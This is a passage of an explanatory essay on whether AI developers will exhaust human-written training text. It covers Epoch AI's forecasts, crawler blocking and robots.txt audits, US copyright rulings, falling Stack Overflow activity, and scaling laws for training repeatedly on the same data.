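The other method is to project training compute and calculate how much text a compute-optimal model would need. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year. Since the text needed grows as the square root of compute, it would grow 2 to 2.2 times a year, a little less than the historical trend. This method can account for limits on hardware and spending, which an extrapolation of past training sets ignores.

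In the final projection, some simulated futures follow the historical trend and others follow compute. The median year for using the whole stock is 2028, and the 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

Errors in the estimated size of the stock have little effect on these dates. When training sets grow 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months, and making it ten times as large delays it by about two years and eight months. A stock of 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the 90% interval, would bring the median forward by a little over a year, and 1,000 trillion would delay it by slightly more. So most of the six-year width of the forecast must come from uncertainty about demand. Whether developers keep enlarging their training sets this quickly matters much more than better counts of web pages.

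### How overtraining changes the date

To see how far developers might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer that sells tokens, and looked for the size of model and training set that would earn the most:

maximise I × (P − 2N) − 6ND, subject to 6ND + 2NI = C₀

Here, I is the number of tokens sold, P is the price of each, and C₀ is the total compute the developer has. N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before, so 2N is the cost of producing one token and 6ND is the cost of training. (P is in units of compute, so that the price and the costs are comparable.) Customers buy according to:

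I = I₀ × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^(−r) × P^(−h)

The first bracket is the part of the loss that more parameters or more text can remove. Sales rise by about r% if this part falls by 1%, and fall by about h% if the price rises by 1%. When customers care a lot about price, the developer does better with a small model trained on a lot of text.

The results depend heavily on r and h, which nobody has measured. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model is nearly compute-optimal. Raising h to 2 gives five times as many tokens per parameter. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increases with compute and is about a hundredfold at 5×10²⁵ FLOP.

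In the 2024 summary, fivefold overtraining moves the date from 2028 to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025. These shifts roughly match the square-root rule. Fivefold overtraining needs about 2.2 times as much text, roughly one year's growth, and hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much, nearly three years' growth.

This model leaves out the cost of getting text. That's reasonable while text is plentiful, but a developer close to the limit would have to pay more for each extra token and would probably overtrain less, so I put little weight on the 2025 date.

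A developer with no more text could also undertrain, which means making the model larger while the training set stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues find that this can improve a model as much as up to 100 times more compute would with unlimited text. That roughly agrees with the earlier calculation from Besiroglu's constants, in which unlimited parameters were worth about seven times as much text, or some 50 times as much compute. To get this improvement, the developer would actually have to use 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining could keep models improving, ever more slowly, for another three to six years.

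The 2024 paper concludes that developers will probably overcome the shortage by generating synthetic data, training models on other kinds of data and using data more efficiently. News reports about the forecast tend to give only its dates.

### Do models need more than people can produce?

So far, training sets have been smaller than the amount of text people upload in a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. Llama 3's training set, one of the largest disclosed that year, had 15 trillion tokens, drawn from many years of text. By that estimate, people uploaded 12 to 33 times as much text in 2024 alone as Llama 3 used.

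If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would start to need new text faster than people upload it by the end of the decade. A set of 400 trillion tokens in 2028 would be about as large as one year's uploads. The following year's set would need another 560 trillion tokens, which is more than even the high estimate of uploads in 2024.

Developers can't use most of those uploads, though. If they kept the same 10% to 40% as they do from the web, they would have 18 to 200 trillion tokens a year. Most of what people write also evidently goes into messages and closed platforms, or disappears. At 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year, uploads could replace all the text in Google's index every one to three years, yet the index hasn't been growing.

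"Can produce" could also cover much more than uploads. The 2022 version of the paper cites a study in which people spoke an average of 16,000 words a day. Eight billion people talking at that rate would produce about 58,000 trillion tokens a year, more than 100 times the forecast's stock for 2028. Villalobos and colleagues thought that a multi-year, worldwide effort to record all text messages, phone calls and video meetings might collect about 10,000 trillion words, but considered this far outside what people would accept. A rich company such as Google could probably get about 100 trillion words, and all the big technology companies together about 1,000 trillion.

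Paying people to write more wouldn't help much with quantity. Suppose a developer hired 10 million writers. By the 2022 version's estimate, a professional can write a book of 100,000 words in half a year, which is 200,000 words or 250,000 tokens a year. Then:

10 million writers × 250,000 tokens = 2.5 trillion tokens a year

Ten million writers, each producing 250,000 tokens a year, would take six years to write as much text as Llama 3 was trained on, and 160 years to write 400 trillion tokens. At $20,000 a year each, their wages would total $200 billion a year. Even if they typed 40 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year without stopping to think, they would produce 60 trillion tokens a year and need almost seven years to reach 400 trillion, and most of that text would presumably be too poor to be worth reading.

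So people produce plenty of words. What developers could run short of is decent writing that they're able to get hold of.

### Why the first version gave earlier dates

People often quote the 2022 version as predicting that high-quality text would run out in 2024, by 2026, or by 2027. All of these dates are in the paper or follow from it. If training sets follow their historical trend, the median date is mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The compute-based projection gives a median of early 2024. The abstract says "likely before 2026", which is roughly where the intervals end, and the list of main findings gives 2023 to 2027. The 2024 summary describes the prediction as 2024, the year of both medians.

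The same paper gave much later median dates for other data. They were 2032 and 2040 for text of all qualities, depending on the method, and 2046 and 2038 for images.

The early date came from a narrow definition of high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues found that books, scientific papers and computer code made up roughly 30% to 50% of the training sets of the time, and selected web pages made up most of the rest. They estimated how many books, papers and lines of code existed, and assumed that these would keep the same share of any future high-quality training set. This gave about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. Under this method, the number of books and papers limits how much web text is counted. If developers can use more web pages without adding more books, the stock is much larger.

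The work behind RefinedWeb found that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated sources. According to the 2024 summary, which cites that work, this finding made the estimated stock of high-quality text five times as large. Allowing for repetition multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. Starting from about 10 trillion tokens, these two changes give 100 to 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase to 300 trillion.

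The estimate of the raw web did not grow between 2022 and 2024, but Villalobos and colleagues changed their view of how much of that text was useful. The 2022 version combined five methods, whose medians ranged from 96 trillion words, based on Common Crawl, to 146,000 trillion, based on recorded speech. The combined median was 740 trillion words, or about 930 trillion tokens, compared with 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web in 2024.

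This made the stock about 30 times as large but moved the date by only four years. Because demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, a thirtyfold increase in the stock delays the date by 3.9 years, so the two forecasts are more consistent than they appear from their dates.

The researchers were also less worried in 2022 than the dates made them sound. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a post that accompanied the paper, gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That figure is an informed opinion from a poll of a few members of the Epoch AI team, not an output of the model.

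### How the forecasts compare with what happened

The 2022 version was roughly right about demand. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, so by 2024 a training set had passed the estimated 9 trillion words of high-quality text. But the paper underestimated how much of this text was available, and developers found more and carried on.

It's harder to judge the 2024 version, because the companies with the largest models have stopped publishing the relevant numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their most compute-intensive models. Most of the recent figures come from Chinese companies that release their models for anyone to download:

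| Model | Date | Disclosed training tokens | Extrapolation for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 24 to 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 32 trillion | 58 to 86 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 58 to 86 trillion |

The first figure comes from Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). The Decoder gives the exact figures for the two DeepSeek models, while DeepSeek itself says "more than 32T". All three are well below the trend. From Llama 3 in April 2024 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro two years later, training set size grew by a factor of 2.2, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a training set wouldn't reach 400 trillion tokens until late 2032, at the end of the forecast's 80% interval. If growth returned to 2.4 times a year, it would reach that size in early 2029.

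But these companies have much less compute than the leaders, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or about 50 times as much.

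A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 41 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the stock. But DeepSeek used nearly six times as much text as the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests for its compute. If xAI had kept the same proportions, it would have needed roughly 240 trillion tokens, which approaches the whole effective stock. I doubt it used nearly that many, because some of the compute in recent training runs goes to reinforcement learning, and that rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Still, the disclosed figures can't rule out that a leading company is much closer to the limit than DeepSeek is. Patel's upper figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens would imply that some already are, though no company has disclosed a training set of that size.

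The compute side of the forecast has held up better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still has training compute growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase from Grok 4 to the forecast's 5×10²⁸ FLOP would take a little under three years, which again gives 2028. It is now less certain that developers will use that compute to train on more human text.

The 2024 forecast remains the standard one, and in 2026 Stanford HAI still quoted the forecast's range of 2026 to 2032. In June 2024, Epoch AI's own list of trends included the size of training sets and when they would use all public text. The November 2026 version includes neither, and instead covers compute, chips, data centres and model capabilities.

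### Languages with less text

The forecast treats text in all languages as a single stock, but a developer who needs text in a particular language can run out much sooner. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, and all other languages combined make up the remaining 55%.

If Chinese accounts for a twentieth of Common Crawl, there are about 6.5 trillion tokens of raw Chinese text in it. Keeping 20% of that and allowing for the same repetition as before leaves an effective stock of about 4 trillion tokens. Even if Chinese had the same share of the whole indexed web, the effective stock would be only about 16 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model only on Chinese web pages would already have run out of text.

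Chinese developers also train on English and other languages. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on more multilingual data, along with selected scientific papers and technical reports. A model can learn most of its mathematics and programming from English text and use them when answering in Chinese. This works less well for subjects written about mainly in Chinese, such as local court decisions or regional history, so for those subjects the shortage affects coverage as well as quantity.

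Web archives probably make the shortage look worse than it is. Villalobos and colleagues cite another estimate that only about 20% of the web's content is in English. If that estimate and their own figure for English text are both right, the indexed web would have about 920 trillion tokens in other languages, instead of 280 trillion. Much of the missing text may be in places that Google and Common Crawl don't reach, and a Chinese company with access to Chinese platforms might be able to get some that an American company couldn't.

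## Is human text becoming harder to obtain?

Estimates of the data stock measure how much text exists, but developers can train only on text they can collect. The owners of many well-known websites now refuse AI companies' crawlers, the programs that visit sites and download their pages, and US courts are still deciding how much copyrighted text developers may use. So far, refusals have removed only a small part of the total, but they are much more common among news sites and other professionally edited sources.

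### How a website refuses AI crawlers

The oldest way to ask crawlers to stay off a site is a text file called robots.txt, in which the site's owner names crawlers and lists the pages they should avoid. The example in Liu, Luo and colleagues' *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) allows Google's search crawler on every page, disallows GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, from the whole site, and disallows all other crawlers from one directory. Owners have to know the name of each crawler they want to refuse, or else refuse all of them, including those of search engines and archives. Of the 203 professional artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

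Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service, or block crawlers through a network provider such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between a site and its visitors. Only network blocking can prevent a download, though a disguised crawler may still get through. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared one. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

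Many website owners refuse to give AI companies access to their text because those companies send them few readers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic.

### How far a refusal binds

Following robots.txt is voluntary. When Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own sites, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl obeyed the file, but ByteDance's did not. In a larger study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded visits by 130 bots to 36 of their university's websites and tried three increasingly strict versions of the file on one busy site. Bots complied less as the rules got stricter, and AI search crawlers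 rarely checked the file at all. Some of the bots that broke the rules may have been falsely using a reputable crawler's name.

TollBit, which sells publishers ways to charge AI bots, reports that 30% of AI bots' page downloads in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which reports the figure, shows that it includes downloads by bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to these bots because a person asked for the page. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often training crawlers disobey robots.txt.

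In the United States, ignoring a site's robots.txt file doesn't in itself break the law against circumventing technical protections. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI on that ground, and in 2025 the federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his reasoning that the instructions are "merely requests", which a crawler can disregard. In *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), he also refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim. Neither decision settles whether copying the articles infringed copyright.

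A refusal has more legal force in the European Union. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that EU law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved this use in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations.

### How much of the web refuses

The first large audit was *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative research collective. It covers C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training sets made from Common Crawl. The researchers took the 2,000 websites that contributed the most tokens to each set, about 3,950 sites after removing duplicates. They added a random sample of 10,000 from the ten million sites that appear in all three sets. They then used the Internet Archive's old copies to track each site's robots.txt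 and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

Longpre and colleagues counted text as restricted if the site's robots.txt fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By that measure, the restricted share of the three training sets they studied rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service placed some restriction on 45% to 55% of all tokens, though the researchers say that most crawlers ignore these terms.

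These figures overstate what most companies lost, because a site that refuses one crawler may allow another. Among the largest sites in C4, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens refused OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta.

Later measurements give very different rates, mainly because they cover different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited sites, and AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the top 10,000. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million mostly small sites under the national domains of Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, 2026) covers almost 100 leading British and American news sites, and Daily Maverick's *'Extraction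 without compensation'* (2026) covers 263 South African ones.

| Sites | Date | Crawlers refused | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five national domains | October 2026 | Any AI crawler or AI training | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) |
| Million most visited | August/September 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited | August/September 2025 | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Top 10,000, if robots.txt was readable | November 2026 | GPTBot | 16.8% |
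| South African news | September 2026 report | Any AI crawler | 30.4% |
| Leading British and American news | January 2026 | Any of six training crawlers | 79% |

Estimates also depend on the counting method. AnswerIndex originally put the share of sites blocking GPTBot at 25.2% because it had counted sites that denied it access to their robots.txt as blocking every crawler. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, gives nearly 40% for top sites, presumably because it uses a broader definition.

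Refusals are also easy to miss. Lawenda's lists of sites come from Common Crawl, so they rarely include sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of the working sites refused, compared with 2.9% of those on the list. Blocking by a network provider does not appear in robots.txt.

Big British and American news sites still seem to be closing to AI crawlers. In February 2024, 61 of 106 (58%) refused at least one. In January 2026, 79% did, though the two counts used slightly different lists. The South African rate has barely moved since December 2025, when it was 29.7%. According to Daily Maverick, small publishers often stay open to crawlers, partly because they depend on Google for readers.

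For the rest of the web, much depends on the settings that a few service providers choose. Lawenda found that one e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list. Shoptet refuses training by default, and about 60% of its Czech shops carry the refusal. Where owners must turn on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1% do.

Cloudflare is a much larger provider, carrying more than 16% of internet traffic. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers by default from pages with advertisements on websites new to its service. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that existing free accounts also get this setting unless their owners opt out. If owners keep the default as often as Shoptet's customers do, refusals could rise much faster than surveys from 2025 suggest.

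### What refusals cost developers

When a website bars a crawler, it stops new downloads but doesn't delete old copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages. Developers who already have the collection can still train on those pages, but they can't collect the sites' new writing. Developers who start crawling today can't collect either.

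Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how models perform when their training data excludes every site that refuses AI crawlers. Excluding the sites that refused in January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens from the FineWeb-Edu collection. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full collection and another on the remainder, each on 100 billion tokens. The models averaged 42.5% and 42.8%, respectively, on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. Its score probably didn't fall because other sites repeat the same facts. Medicine was an exception, since restoring the excluded medical publishers late in training improved the model's medical knowledge.

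Because all three models were trained on the same number of tokens, the experiment tests the effect of changing the mixture of text, not of reducing the amount. Small models also retain few rare facts, so a larger model might lose more.

A smaller stock of human text would barely change the forecast of when training sets will use all of it. If training sets keep growing at their historical rate, removing 8% of the stock brings that date forward by about five weeks. Removing half, as binding terms of service might, brings it forward by less than ten months.

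Quality is a more serious concern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of tokens from the highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of text that an automatic grader rated educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Developers are losing some reliable reporting, but there's no sign yet that web text as a whole is getting worse, unless the grader rates fluent machine-written pages too highly.

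### Who sells text, and at what price

A developer can pay for text that it can't freely collect. Google licensed Reddit's posts in February 2024 (Ibrahim and Zaki, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI made an agreement the same year with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions (Han, Kim and colleagues, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, 2026). News publishers also sell their text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Bild*, *Le Monde* and others allow OpenAI's crawlers but block its rivals', and attribute this to licensing deals.

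Prices are mostly secret. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data, we are running out of open training data*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives a rumoured $60 million a year for Reddit's data. Lambert also says that Reddit makes up 3.4% of Dolma. Since Dolma has between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, depending on the version, that is roughly 80 billion tokens, and:

$60 million ÷ 80 billion tokens ≈ $750 per million tokens

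Developers already have old copies of most of those posts. If a year of new posts adds a tenth as many tokens, the new tokens cost about $7,500 per million. Even at $750 per million, a year's licence for 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set, would cost about $11 billion. At these prices, licences can fill particular gaps but are an expensive way to get most of a training set. By Lambert's estimate, generating text with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, cost $7.50 per million tokens, a hundredth of the $750 licence price.

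Lambert concludes that open data are running out, rather than data in general. He argues that the largest companies can buy licences, process video and draw on their users' conversations, while smaller companies and researchers depend on free collections. He thinks the largest companies don't badly need the licensed text, but pay for it to avoid lawsuits and because the price keeps smaller competitors out.

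Among the top 10,000 sites, 17.8% block Common Crawl's crawler, more than block any other. An owner who blocks it to keep text from OpenAI also keeps the text from universities and small companies. Google probably gains most from such blocking, because few sites can risk disappearing from its search results. Engadget quotes Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, as saying that the largest search engine can reach about twice as much information as leading AI companies can. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announces an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and stay in search results, which should reduce Google's advantage.

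Lambert also points to the big companies' record spending on computers as evidence that they don't expect a shortage. This is weaker evidence, since they could use the same computers to run models for customers. Smaller developers haven't run out of text altogether either, as the training sets of DeepSeek's 2026 models show.

### What US copyright law allows

US courts haven't settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted text. AI companies rely on fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and on whether it harms the market for the original. Two federal judges in California ruled on it in June 2025:

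- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. Keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He wrote that such copying will often be illegal.

Neither ruling binds other judges. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement sets no precedent and doesn't license the books for future training.

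The settlement covers roughly half a million books at about $3,000 each, or $24,000 per million tokens if a book has 125,000 tokens. Buying a copy for $20 would cost $160 per million tokens, plus the labour of scanning it. If other courts follow Judge Alsup, books will remain a fairly cheap legal source of text, but a small one. Half a million books contain about 60 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Llama 3's training set.

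In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for the AI company ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal database. But the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle whether training chatbots on copyrighted text is fair use. It also doesn't bind the New York court that is hearing the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those suits were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

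The outcome could affect supply far more than robots.txt does. If higher courts decide that training requires permission, developers may have to stop using text they collected years ago and pay for anything new.

### Do people publish less because they ask AI instead?

The clearest case is Stack Overflow, where people posted fewer questions and answers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) reports that users posted between 240,000 and 280,000 questions a month from September 2021 to January 2023, and fewer than 180,000 a month from April 2023. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) finds that the number of answers fell 22%, from 543,533 before the release to 425,391 after it.

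The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) therefore compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less likely to replace people. It attributes a 15.6% fall in posts to ChatGPT, and the version published in 2024 raises this to 25%. Another study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite puts the average fall at 14%. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that such comparisons also pick up anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

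Their own study of Reddit shows how misleading such comparisons can be. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell 18% after the release, but those communities had been shrinking at about that rate for years.

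A rise in machine-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones, so Ibrahim and Zaki also ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts. The machine-written share rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice groups than in the hobby groups, too little to hide even the smallest fall that earlier studies reported for Reddit.

The kinds of questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow are better evidence than the totals that people started asking chatbots instead. Han and colleagues classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the sample before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in basic questions was mainly in topics with many earlier posts, which chatbots had probably learned well. The mix of topics had not shifted in a similar way between 2019 and 2022.

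These percentages don't show that people now write more about hard problems. If the total number of questions fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced ones fell too.

The amount of lost text is tiny. If a question and its answers average 1,000 tokens, 100,000 fewer questions a month means 1.2 billion fewer tokens a year, less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. The effect on coverage could be larger, because a new programming tool has no archive of old answers. Programmers who ask a chatbot about the tool still write down their problem, but only the chatbot's owner receives it, and no experienced colleague posts a tested solution that others can read or use to train models.

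## How much more can a model learn from the same text?

A developer who can't get new text can train on the old text again. The 2024 forecast already includes about three passes, or complete readings of the training set, in its effective stock. Up to about four passes, repeated text is nearly as good as new text. After that the benefit shrinks, and further passes can make a model worse. Since 2025, several teams have found ways to benefit from more passes, but with thousands of times less text than leading models use.

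### What a repeated pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. They assume that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If the fraction is 6%, which is roughly what they found, U tokens of text are worth U on the first pass, 0.94U on the second, 0.94²U on the third, and so on. They approximate the sum of this series as:

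D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

D′ is the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much as training on the repeated text, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R\* is a constant, about 15.4 in the experiments, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula.

For four passes, R is 3, and for forty passes it is 39. Per token of unique text, this gives:

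4 passes: 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7

40 passes: 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−39/15.4)) ≈ 15.2

Training a model on the same billion tokens four times is worth about as much as training it once on 3.7 billion fresh tokens, so almost none of the compute is wasted. Forty passes are worth 15.2 billion fresh tokens but take as much compute as training on 40 billion. The fortieth pass adds only about 8% of what a pass over fresh text would, and repetition can never be worth more than 16.4 times the original text.

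There is good evidence that training a model on the same text four times works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens for four passes. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one pass on 178 billion different tokens.

The result for forty passes is much less certain, because other teams that fitted the same formula to their own models got different constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found an R\* of about 8, while *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found about 31. With these values, four passes are worth 3.5 to 3.9 times the original text, but forty passes could be worth 9 to 23 times.

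Villalobos and colleagues estimated that repetition could multiply the stock by at most 15, but used 5 in their forecast because developers typically made only one to four passes over their data. If developers made forty passes, 100 trillion usable tokens would be equivalent to about 1,500 trillion, five times the forecast's effective stock. With training sets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, that would delay the date the data runs out by less than two years.

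Repetition also lets developers be more selective about the text they use. Muennighoff and colleagues selected the quarter of their web text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and found that training on it almost twice worked better than training once on a larger, unfiltered set. Repeating a small part of a training set many times is riskier. In earlier work they cite, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

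### Why repetition stops helping

A model can get better at predicting its training text by learning patterns that also hold elsewhere, or by memorising the text. For example, "She poured the milk into her coffee" might come from a story set in a café called Brandl's. On the first pass, the name doesn't help the model predict "coffee". After fifty passes, a large model may have memorised that "coffee" comes at this point in the story about Brandl's. Its error on that token is then close to zero, but what it memorised doesn't help it predict other stories.

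*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical version of this and shows that a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can reduce its training error by relying almost entirely on clues like the café's name. Researchers detect this by measuring loss on text they held out of training. When loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on the held-out text, the model is overfitting.

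Muennighoff's formula can't describe overfitting, because D′ never falls as passes increase. His team left most of the runs in which extra passes or parameters did harm out of the fit, on the grounds that a developer could simply stop training earlier or use a smaller model. Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The text term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term, the penalty, grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. The constant P measures how readily models overfit under a given training method.

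They also fitted a more detailed version, with exponents on R, N and U, to models with up to 500 million parameters that read their text up to 16 times. Its constants make it possible to calculate what repetition is worth for models of different sizes. The table does this for 200 million unique tokens, and gives the value as a multiple of that text:

| Passes | Muennighoff's formula | Lovelace's, 50 million parameters | Lovelace's, 250 million parameters |
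|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 2.7 |

The formulas give similar results for four passes through the text. At sixteen passes, the smaller model is still improving, but the larger one has got worse since the eighth because it has enough parameters to memorise the text.

This affects how developers should use extra compute when they have no more text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Muennighoff's formula builds on the Chinchilla formula, and Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants, which were fitted to DeepMind's training runs instead of Muennighoff's. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff's runs, his formula also favoured larger models. They then tested both recommendations with 500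 million tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP. Following Muennighoff's original formula, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven passes and got a loss of 2.96. Using their own formula, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters for three passes and got a loss of 2.88, where lower is better.

### Making memorisation harder

Regularisation means changing the training process so that a model memorises less. The most common method is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training keeps pushing a parameter back away from zero if it helps to predict thousands of different passages, but a parameter that helps with only one mostly shrinks away.

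In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University studied what developers could achieve with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even though the team had tuned the number of passes for each.

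They then tuned weight decay as well. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual value. With that change, larger models did better again, and loss followed this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The limit for a single model of unlimited size is therefore 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the standard way.

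Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles. An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of passages. The developers then combine the models' predictions of the next token. Each model tends to learn somewhat different patterns and make somewhat different mistakes, so the combined prediction is usually better than any one model's. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

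The table shows how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss:

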